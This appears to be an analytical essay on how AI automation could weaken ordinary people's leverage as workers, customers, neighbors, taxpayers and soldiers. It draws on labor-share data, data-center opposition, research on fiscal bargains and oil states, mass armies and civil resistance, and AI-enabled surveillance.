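American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues had described labor's share of US output as stable at around 60% for over a century. The figures differ partly because estimates near 60% usually count some self-employment income as pay.

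A much larger fall is possible. In the most extreme of three scenarios Anthropic has published, labor's share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job. In These Times, a left-wing magazine, reported the scenario in *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* in December 2026, but thinks the AI investment boom is more likely to collapse.

AI's ability to replace remote workers has risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A company whose freelancers refused to work could now get acceptable results from AI on perhaps two projects in five. The index covers only remote work, however,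 and a company could not build a car this way.

Changes in employment have been smaller, and they appeared early among beginners. In the August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. An employer that stops hiring beginners may never face a strike over it, because the people it never hired have no work to withhold.

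The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-center employment was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, even though call centers might seem an obvious place for AI to replace people. In the Philippines, contact centers and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association, cited by The Straits Times.

None of these figures measures leverage directly, and the labor share can mislead in both directions, because workers with the same small share of income could be nearly powerless or able to shut down the economy. In the production function with K and L at 1, and with the same assumption about pay as before, labor's share is 1 − a for any r. When a is 0.95, workers receive 5% of income. A walkout would cut output by about 10% if r is 0.5 but would stop all production if r is −1.

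Labor's share can fall for reasons that have little to do with replacing people, such as a few dominant firms raising their prices and profits. It can also stay steady after workers have lost leverage. The writers' contract sets minimum pay until 2030 however good AI becomes at writing, and the national labor share includes the salaries of executives and AI researchers. Measuring leverage would require knowing how much output an employer would lose if particular workers left, and how long it would take to replace them.

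### Customers and their income

Customers can hurt a firm by refusing to buy. In the spring of 1902, the few meatpackers that dominated the market raised the price of kosher meat on New York's Lower East Side from 12 to 18 cents a pound. Two residents, Fanny Levy and Sarah Edelson, went door to door and organized a boycott that grew to about 20,000 people. Within weeks the price fell to 14 cents.

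Levine (2026), who works for New York City's consumer protection agency, opens *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI* with this story and argues that such a boycott would be much harder to organize today. A grocery app can set a different price for each shopper, based on past purchases, home address and which other shops are nearby. Neighbors may not realize that they face the same problem, and organizers have no single price to print on a flyer. In Levine's account, this makes people less likely to act together.

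AI could also make boycotts less damaging by leaving ordinary people with less money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP. Suppose a company gets $70 of every $100 in revenue from ordinary households. A boycott that stops a tenth of their purchases costs it $7. If most income later goes to the owners of AI, and households supply only $20 of every $100, the same boycott costs it $2. Public payments could keep people shopping after they lose their wages, but the government would then decide how much spending they could withhold.

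Boycotts are poorly suited to structural harms. The women of the Lower East Side had an identifiable opponent, and they could eat something other than beef. Supporters of the rejected applicants would have to stop buying from nearly every large employer in the region, since no competitor hires differently, and many of the applicants would have no income to withhold.

### Neighbors and data centers

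AI companies need land, electricity and water for their data centers, and often a local government's permission to build them. Residents object to the noise, the emissions, the demand for power and water, and the cost of new infrastructure. A retired person can oppose a zoning change as effectively as an engineer, so automation doesn't directly weaken this leverage.

Residents have often used their leverage against data centers in 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 US projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch, reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a separate count by the firm Relae, limited to canceled projects, which found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Those 16 projects were worth an estimated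 $64 billion. Local governments rejected seven of them and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Local governments have also imposed moratoria, or temporary bans on new construction. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to adopt one (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). New York has gone further with a statewide moratorium on the largest data centers. Many governments now act before any developer has proposed a project (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Voters favored tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers decided by the day after November's midterm elections (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Days after the elections, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

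All this has slowed the industry less than one might expect. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported in October on a project-by-project analysis of more than 300 local moratoria by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts of data centers planned in the areas covered (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Most moratoria did not apply to the planned site, did not affect the permit the developer needed, or did not cover the period when it planned to build. The estimate left out a pause in Texas. Companies still expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027.

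The two sets of findings are compatible, because a town can block a project without stopping the company from building elsewhere. In Emerson's terms, the company depends on permission from some town but seldom from any particular one. Towns that want the tax revenue may undercut those that refuse, much as workers without a union undercut one another. A statewide moratorium reduces that competition, although companies can still build in another state.

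A town has the most leverage before it approves a data center. Once the center is running, the company needs little from the town beyond continued supplies of power and water.

Residents also have much more power over a data center's effects on their town than over how its computers are used. If a county refused every data center because it feared automated hiring, local employers could keep screening applicants with software that runs in another state.

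## What states need from people as taxpayers

Most governments get most of their money by taxing what people earn, buy and own. Taxes are easier to collect when people accept them, and by many accounts representative government began when rulers gave people a say to win that acceptance. A government that could fund itself with revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to give people a say.

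### The fiscal bargain

Political scientists call this exchange of taxes for political influence a fiscal bargain. The usual example is early modern Europe, where wars were becoming more expensive and kings could no longer pay for them out of rents from royal land and the sale of offices. They tried to tax more of their subjects, but subjects could hide their goods, move them abroad or refuse to pay. Forcing them to pay required officials, soldiers and information about who owned what, all of which cost money. It was often cheaper to strike a deal in which an assembly of taxpayers got a say over taxes and spending, and the taxpayers paid what it had agreed to. Where the assembly granted money for only a short time, the king soon had to ask again, which gave him a reason to keep his promises.

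Taxpayers did not all have the same power to bargain with rulers. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien modeled how a ruler seeking revenue deals with taxpayers who can move their wealth out of reach. In their model, the more easily taxpayers can move their wealth, the closer the ruler's policies come to what they want.

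Suppose a ruler tries to take 30% of everyone's wealth by force. Merchants own 100 in coin and cloth but can hide or ship away 80 of it. Landowners also own 100 but can hide only 10, because land can't be moved. Each group offers to pay 20% of everything it owns in return for a say in government.

| | Merchants | Landowners |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 100 | 100 |
| Wealth the ruler can reach by force | 20 | 90 |
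| Revenue from taking 30% by force | 6 | 27 |
| Revenue from an agreed 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Ruler's gain from a deal | 14 | −7 |

The ruler will give the merchants a say if doing so costs less than 14, and will refuse the landowners. If the ruler also receives 200 a year from an oil field, the merchants' offer still adds 14, but the ruler can easily do without it. An assembly with power over the budget would also want to decide how to spend the 200, so the ruler now has more to lose by granting one.

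Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) assumes that rulers collect as much revenue as they can, within limits set by their bargaining power, the cost of collection and how much they care about the future. Levi argued that taxes are cheapest to collect when people pay almost voluntarily, because they trust the ruler to keep promises and expect others to pay too. Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) applied similar reasoning to a thousand years of European history. Where trade had created much movable wealth, as in the Netherlands, rulers had to negotiate with the merchants who held it. In Russia, where most wealth was land and grain, rulers relied more on force and on landlords who controlled the peasants.

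Some scholars doubt that taxes lead to representation so readily. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in that region had ever produced demands for accountable government. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

Most employees today are closer to the landowners than to the merchants. Their employers report their wages to the tax authority and often deduct the tax before paying them, so they can hide little of their income. Their productivity still gives them leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that taxes wages has its own reason to protect that productivity.

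Suppose automated screening has shut 20,000 applicants out of work, each of whom would pay $8,000 a year in tax if employed. The state is losing $160 million a year. If human review would put them all back to work without displacing anyone, the state would come out ahead by spending $100 million a year on reviewers. But if AI pushed down the wages these people could earn until each would pay only $2,000 a year in tax, the state would recover just $40 million a year and lose money on the reviewers.

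### Does taxing people make them demand more?

It is hard to tell from history whether taxation causes people to demand a voice, because rulers did not choose at random whom to tax. In 2016 a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo randomized which of Kananga's 356 neighborhoods tax collectors would visit in the first citywide property tax campaign. Almost nobody in the city had ever paid the tax. The collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house and asked for payment on the spot.

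*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) found that 11.6% of owners paid the tax in the neighborhoods that collectors visited, compared with 0.1% in the others. Residents of the visited neighborhoods were also about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a town hall meeting with officials or submit a written evaluation of the government, even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. The study measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visit, and the effect showed no sign of fading over that time.

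People on the tax register were more likely to participate, especially if they had not paid the tax. People who had paid were no more likely to participate than people who had not. This is roughly what one would expect if people were bargaining, since only someone who hasn't paid yet can hold out for something. Most comments at the town halls asked for better public services or more inclusive politics in exchange for future taxes. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel notes that bargaining alone can't explain why anyone who had already paid turned up. Some residents may have concluded from the campaign that the government was more capable than they had thought, and therefore more worth talking to.

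In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran an experiment with 1,863 citizens in Indonesia during a public awareness campaign, comparing how people respond to government revenue from taxes and from windfalls such as oil or aid. Taxes made people more motivated to monitor and punish their government, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* A later reanalysis of the data reproduced seven of eight claims, four of them only approximately, according to FORRT's entry *Keeping the Public Purse* in an online record of replications.

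These experiments support the part of the fiscal bargain in which taxed people ask more of their government, but they don't show that governments respond by giving more. Kananga's property tax brought in just under 5% of the province's revenue even after the campaign, so residents who refused to pay could not have done the government much damage. The Kananga experiment also measured what happens when taxes begin, whereas AI might let governments stop relying on taxes from people who have voted all their lives. Those people may go on demanding a say out of habit or principle, in which case they would be as vocal as before but the government would have less reason to listen.

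### The intelligence curse

In their April 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine predict that states living on AI revenue will come to resemble oil-funded rentier states. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through their work and taxes, and because they can affect who holds power by voting or threatening revolt. Schools, roads, courts and unemployment benefits make a population more productive, so a state that taxes its people recovers some of what it spends on them.

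An oil state gets little back from spending on its people, because its money comes from the wells, and it needs to spend only enough to pump and ship the oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. Companies would stop hiring, starting with junior staff, and governments would collect their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Drago and Laine argue that the state would then have no economic reason to fund schools, even though most parents would still want human teachers. This is their answer to the common reply that some jobs will survive because people prefer humans to do them.

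They suggest watching states' sources of revenue for warning signs. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They argue that the curse is taking hold when the revenue of states with advanced AI starts to look more like that of these three countries.

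Governments publish figures on the share of their revenue that comes from ordinary taxpayers, so anyone can check them. But Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources and treat their people very differently. The taxpayer share measures how much revenue a government could lose if ordinary taxpayers stopped paying, and even at Norway's level that is most of the budget. A fall in the share might also be a late warning of lost leverage, because AI companies that spend everything they earn on new data centers may pay little corporate tax for years while their products replace workers.

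### Oil and democracy since 1800

Ross ran the first careful statistical test of whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured oil exports as a share of each economy, scored democracy from 0 to 10, and estimated how oil was related to democracy five years later, after accounting for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the country already was. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

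Exports of food and other farm products did not show the same pattern. Farming employs many people for each dollar of exports, while a few workers can run an oil field. This suggests that the trouble comes from income a state can collect without much of its people's labor, rather than from exporting raw materials as such, which is why the finding matters for the argument about AI.

Ross described several ways oil could have this effect. A government with oil money can tax people lightly, so that they demand less. It can also buy support with public spending or pay for a stronger police force. Or the economy can grow without the spread of education and skilled work that elsewhere helped people to organize. Only light taxation is the fiscal bargain in reverse, so a link between oil and autocracy doesn't by itself show that low taxes are the cause.

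Oil seemed to harm democracy less in richer countries. Ross estimated that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways that such a comparison can miss. One solution is to compare each country only with its own past. When Ross did that, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, a result he reported in a footnote. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that result central to their challenge in 2011. They assembled data on natural resources going back to 1800, compared countries with their own histories and found no sign of a resource curse. They concluded that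 45 of 53 states that relied on natural resources had either benefited or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and as late as 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept better terms, and the money began to go to the state. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the larger producers. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared countries with their own pasts.

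They also objected that Haber and Menaldo's 53 states had no comparison group. Most had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had democratized much more. One of the two was defending his own earlier finding, and much besides oil ownership changed around 1980. Still, they had a good historical reason to expect a break then. The break also supports the idea behind the intelligence curse more directly than Ross's original result does, because oil started to hold back democracy when governments themselves could fund themselves from it.

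Most of this evidence concerns whether autocracies become democratic, but for countries such as the United States, it matters more whether new wealth can undermine an existing democracy. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) examined 12 developing countries with oil discoveries, comparing each with a weighted average of countries that had no such discoveries and had been about equally democratic beforehand. Democracy ended up 8% lower on average than in the comparison groups, and the difference was far larger in some countries. Cameroon, for example, would have counted as a democracy without the oil. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic at the start, showed no clear effect.

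Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence that democracies escape the curse when they discover oil, but two countries are weak support for such a general claim, and the sample did not include Norway or Britain. Masi and Ricciuti's main analysis also dated the change from the year when discoveries peaked, on the theory that rulers tighten their control over the remaining oil as new finds become rarer, so it doesn't show what happens when a country first discovers oil.

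The word "curse" can also mislead readers about living standards. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) studied countries that first became resource-rich through discoveries made since 1950. Income and education rose and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions weakened. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people become better off but lose influence in this way.

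### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states differ widely in what they do for their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares child mortality in Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries had been very poor in the 1970s, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since then. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

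Neither government needed its people's taxes, so the fiscal bargain can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to the revolution that Oman's rulers faced. They traced the decisions through British diplomatic records, because Britain advised and protected the sultan at the time.

Oman had oil revenue from the mid-1960s, but at first ordinary people gained little from it. In 1968 Sultan Said gave 75% of the budget to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would breed rebels, and told the British, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." Meanwhile a revolt in the southern region of Dhofar, driven largely by poverty amid growing oil wealth, had turned into a Marxist movement that aimed to take over the whole country. In 1970 a second group attacked the army in the north. Within weeks Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support.

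Qaboos began to build schools and clinics within days, and he told diplomats that the country's stability depended on rapid development. Oman had 750 schoolchildren in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. The number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil also paid for the army, so Qaboos could afford both to win people over and to fight the rebels, whom he had defeated by 1976.

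Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world since 1950. They estimated that in oil-rich countries where a mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment over the following 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state. Revolutionary movements in countries without oil also had no consistent effect, since rulers there had a motive to be generous but lacked the money.

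Eibl and Hertog's study shows that people whose taxes a state doesn't need can still force it to help them if they can endanger it. In the refusal test, the damage that counts in such a state is a revolution, in which the ruler could lose everything. Revolutionary movements don't arise at random, but the results held up in several checks designed to deal with this. The study did not test whether oil states that face no threat provide less than states without oil, so it does not show that dependence on taxes is unimportant.

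Drago and Laine doubt that this research offers much hope. They argue that a ruler who grants benefits under threat could withdraw them once the threat has passed, and that AI could help states detect rebels early and defeat them with drones. Oman's history counts against the first argument. The leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the end of the 1970s, yet the government has kept up its public services ever since. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programs are hard to reverse partly because cutting them would give the opposition something to rally around. But that deterrent would also weaken if rulers no longer had to fear an opposition.

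### Norway's head start

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It put its oil revenue into a public fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. The country remains one of the richest and most democratic in the world.

The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that when Norway discovered oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. Norwegians already had a voice in government before oil made the state rich, so they did not have to win one afterwards, and they used it to decide what to do with the money.

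This makes Norway the best evidence that democratic institutions can survive a change in how a state is funded, but weaker evidence about a state that doesn't need its people at all. Oil exports were worth about 13% of Norway's economy in the mid-1990s, according to Ross, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. Most Norwegians kept their jobs and went on paying taxes. The government still depended on its citizens for most of its revenue and would have been in serious trouble if they had stopped paying.

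### Where AI revenue differs from oil revenue

Oil money can pay soldiers and officials but can't replace them. A ruler who relies on force risks the troops refusing orders or changing sides, which Eibl and Hertog list among the reasons to prefer welfare to repression. AI that could do the work of police, soldiers and administrators would make repression less risky, so a state living on AI revenue might need its people even less than an oil state does.

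AI also competes for work with the people whose taxes it would replace. An oil state that runs short of money can start taxing its workers, who can earn a living as well as anyone else. If AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people, a state would have few wages left to tax.

Oil runs out and its price sometimes collapses, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, and occasionally have to ask their people for money. Jordan had depended on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad, and a fall in both during the 1980s led to greater pressure for political representation, according to research that Ross cites. If AI revenue keeps growing, as Drago and Laine expect, people would get no such chance to regain leverage. But growing revenue also makes a remedy that costs a fixed amount a smaller sacrifice, and Eibl and Hertog found that rulers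 with plenty of money were the ones who responded to threats with schools and clinics. A very rich state could therefore afford to be generous even if it had only weak reasons to be.

The location of the revenue may also help people. Several leading AI countries are established democracies, unlike most states that became rich from oil, and the evidence from Norway, India and Colombia suggests that such countries are better protected. Some researchers whom Masi and Ricciuti cite even found that oil makes existing democracies more stable. China, also a leading AI power, lacks this protection, and the research on autocracies applies more directly there.

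Private companies, not governments, would be the first to receive most of the income from AI. Ross reports a widely used definition in which a rentier state receives its rents directly, gets them from foreigners, and needs only a few people to help generate them. An American government that taxed American AI companies would fit only the last part well. Its position would be closer to that of oil producers before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Andersen and Ross found no clear resource curse in that period.

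That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a state that gets its revenue from taxing a few companies depends on those companies. Governments could seize control of oil partly because nobody can move an oil field. A data center is hard to move too, but a company can build the next one in another country and copy its AI models there in hours. In Bates and Lien's model, the owners of wealth that moves this easily get a say over policy. The fiscal bargain would then survive, but AI companies would take the place of merchants, and the government would have to consider whether a law against automated hiring might drive them away.

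Countries without large AI companies could lose tax revenue if their firms replaced workers with AI services bought from abroad. Their governments would collect less tax on wages, while much of the profit would go to companies that another government taxes. Such a state would still need its people's money, but they would have less income to tax, and a government without funds can't provide an expensive remedy however much pressure it is under.

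## What states need from people as soldiers, police and officials

A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still need people to fight its wars and carry out its orders. States that needed large armies sometimes gave political rights in return for service. Soldiers, police and officials also have influence because they can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly.

### Votes for soldiers

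Mass armies of conscripts appeared in Europe after the French Revolution. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) offers a theory of why the elites who relied on them sometimes gave ordinary men the vote. A state can force a man into uniform, but officers can't easily tell how hard he is fighting, so he needs a reason to want to win. The elite can promise him a share of the country's wealth, but he knows that in peacetime they will need him less and will want to keep the money. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because whoever made it will later have the power and the motive to break it. The vote solves this by letting former soldiers tax the rich themselves.

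The theory predicts that elites extend the vote only when the danger from abroad is moderate. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose soldiers won't fight unless they expect a reward, and the country loses the war if they don't fight. The elite would lose 30 by giving them the vote and 10 by paying them the promised money after the war. There is a one in five chance of another war, which the country would lose if the elite had broken its promise.

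| Cost of defeat to the elite | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Do soldiers believe a promise of money? | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | No, since 4 is less than 10 | Concedes nothing, because the vote costs more than defeat |
| 40 | 8 | No, since 8 is less than 10 | Extends the vote |
| 100 | 20 | Yes, since 20 is more than 10 | Pays the money and keeps power |

The theory applies only to mass armies. Ticchi and Vindigni cite an argument by the political scientist Brian Downing that early modern wars, which rulers fought with professional soldiers, destroyed many of continental Europe's parliaments. An army of machines would be more like those professional forces, because it would not depend on the general population's willingness to fight.

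Many countries extended the vote during or soon after major wars. Ticchi and Vindigni's list of countries that introduced universal suffrage includes Denmark and Norway in 1915, Austria and Sweden in 1918, and Germany and the Netherlands in 1919. But Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War, so their governments were not rewarding men for fighting in it. The dates alone are therefore weak evidence that governments extended the vote in return for military service.

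Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues ran a better test in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), using data from 1817 onward on countries where some men still couldn't vote. The data covered 1,371 country-years and included 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. In countries without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension was about 1.5% a year, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. The pattern held when they compared each country only with its own past. They found no such link for reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom states rarely conscripted.

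They also tested whether rulers gave way because they feared the men they had armed. If so, the danger should be greatest just after a war, when the troops come home, and it should lead to wider reforms, such as free elections and governments that answer to parliament. Conscription had no clear link to such reforms, even after wars. This suggests that conscripts received a specific reward for their service. The reward could be modest. Germany gave men over 25 the vote in 1871, after its war with France, but the parliament they elected could not dismiss the government.

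In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and asks which causes automation might remove. Von Knebel accepts that elites extended rights to recruit large armies, but doubts that fear of an armed public was the main cause of democracy. Countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

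But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat from a mass uprising, since people can bring down a government without guns. Von Knebel also concentrates on transitions that leaders started or assisted and largely sets revolutions aside, which makes fear of revolt look less important. Even some of those leaders seem to have feared revolt. The review cites Earl Grey, the British prime minister who extended the vote in 1832, who reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution."

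### Taxes on the rich

A right to vote doesn't correct a harm by itself. Heavy taxes on the rich come closer because they cost powerful people money, and there is good evidence that mass war produced them.

In April 1917 Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, and unions and the political left responded by calling for the "conscription of wealth." In July the government introduced an income tax. Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, use this case to illustrate their general argument that people support taxing the rich when they believe the state has favored the rich in some other way, such as by sending poorer men to fight.

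Their data cover the top income tax rates of 20 countries since 1800. They estimate that mobilizing a mass army for war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, and find no evidence that giving more people the vote raised it. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* notes that in 1900 the average top rate was lower in advanced economies where all men could vote than in those where not all men could. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, report the same contrast for inheritance taxes.

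The taxes rose more steeply for people with high incomes. In Britain, people with an income of £100 a year paid 5.4% of it in tax in 1913 and 9.9% in 1918. For people with £10,000 a year, the share rose from 8% to 42.5%.

The vote may still have mattered. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's models, mobilization raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point elsewhere. In their other model, the difference could have been due to chance. If the larger estimate is right, governments compensated people for their sacrifice mainly where those people could vote them out.

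Governments may also have taxed the rich simply because they had war debts to pay. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) addresses this by comparing British constituencies, which all shared the same national debt but some of which lost many more men than others. Tchaouchev mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. For each extra percentage point in that rate, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections from 1918 to 1935. MPs from constituencies with higher death rates were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, especially Conservatives, whose party traditionally opposed them.

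Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too. War deaths also don't always push politics toward redistribution. Tchaouchev cites research showing that German communities with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right.

Military service did not guarantee a remedy either. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) argue that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that this tax increase was much smaller in countries where war had badly damaged factories and other capital, because people there worried that high taxes would slow rebuilding.

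### After the mass army

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that mass armies belonged to a particular stage of technology. Before railroads, an army that stayed in one place soon used up the food nearby, so a force of millions would have starved. Trains could carry food and ammunition to such a force, and the telegraph let commanders control it. Later, guided missiles let states destroy distant targets without large numbers of troops.

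In data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, states mobilized an average of 1.6% of their populations in wartime during the eighteenth century. The share rose by about two percentage points after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railroads, and fell by about as much after 1970, as cruise missiles developed. It did not clearly jump after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army. The decline after 1970 is less certain, because great powers fought few wars in that period, and mostly against much weaker opponents.

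Many democracies have since ended conscription without taking the vote from anyone. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States in 1973, and Germany in 2011. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was still drafting young men for Vietnam, and kept the lower age after the draft ended.

This is good evidence that a right can outlast the military need that helped to create it. High taxes on the rich did not last as well. The top US income tax rate was 91% for most of the 1950s and had fallen to 28% by 1988. Scheve and Stasavage argue that such taxes lost support across rich countries partly because, once the wars ended, so did the argument that the rich owed something to those who had fought. They found little evidence that globalization or new worries about economic growth explained the decline.

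People therefore kept the vote but lost much of a costly remedy that military service had helped them win. The survival of the vote is only partly reassuring, because these governments still needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and police. Nobody has yet seen what happens to voting rights when a state no longer needs people in any of these roles.

The decline of the mass army may not be permanent. Sweden suspended conscription in 2010 and decided in 2017 to bring it back. Russia called up about 300,000 reservists in 2022, and in 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for its draft from 27 to 25. Both armies use enormous numbers of drones and have still needed more soldiers.

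### When people refuse orders

In April 1961 a group of French generals seized power in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Many of their soldiers were conscripts, who refused to follow rebel officers, and the revolt collapsed within days.

Ingesson and colleagues also credit the conscripts with defeating the revolt, but consider the case an exception. Conscripts helped overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973. Across the study's data, democracies with conscription were no less likely to suffer coups than those without it. Soldiers who want to refuse have trouble coordinating, and Ingesson and colleagues think officers' attitudes matter more than how an army recruits its troops.

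Refusal by soldiers and police seems to matter a great deal in mass uprisings. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. By their estimate, nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of this is probably reverse causation, because soldiers are quicker to abandon a government that already looks likely to fall.

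A refusal can also fail. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him and found other commanders. In early June the army forced its way into the city and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Refusal is much like a strike, because it stops a government only if the government can't find enough other people to do the job.

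Officials usually refuse in less dramatic ways. A human caseworker at the benefits agency could see that a claimant's work history was irregular because automated screening had rejected their job applications, and approve the claim anyway. Another could tell a journalist what the system was doing. Neither could force a policy change alone, but they could reduce the damage and help the public understand it.

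Officials can also obstruct a remedy. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials across the South delayed desegregation for years. An automated administration might have carried out the ruling more faithfully. Automation therefore makes it easier for leaders to deliver a remedy they want, but it removes the protection that officials can provide when leaders refuse one.

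### Fewer people, fewer refusals

Suppose a ruler has 12,000 police and needs 10,000 of them to break up a protest. The operation fails if more than 2,000 refuse. If AI takes over most of the watching and fighting, so that 500 police are enough, the operation fails only if more than 11,500 refuse. Even if the police are just as reluctant as before, their refusal is much less likely to stop the ruler.

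Secrets also become easier to keep. Suppose everyone who learns of an illegal order has a 1% chance of leaking it. If 200 people have to know, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

If only ten people have to know, the risk of a leak is about 10%. A ruler can also choose ten people much more carefully than 200. If careful selection reduced each person's chance of leaking to 0.1%, the risk would fall to about 1%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but one person's courage can encourage others.

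Surveillance used to require many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. AI can search camera footage, messages and financial records without such a large workforce. The forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites an index that found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries as early as 2019, including facial recognition in 64. Better surveillance can help a government find organizers before they have many followers, and identify officers who might refuse an order before giving it.

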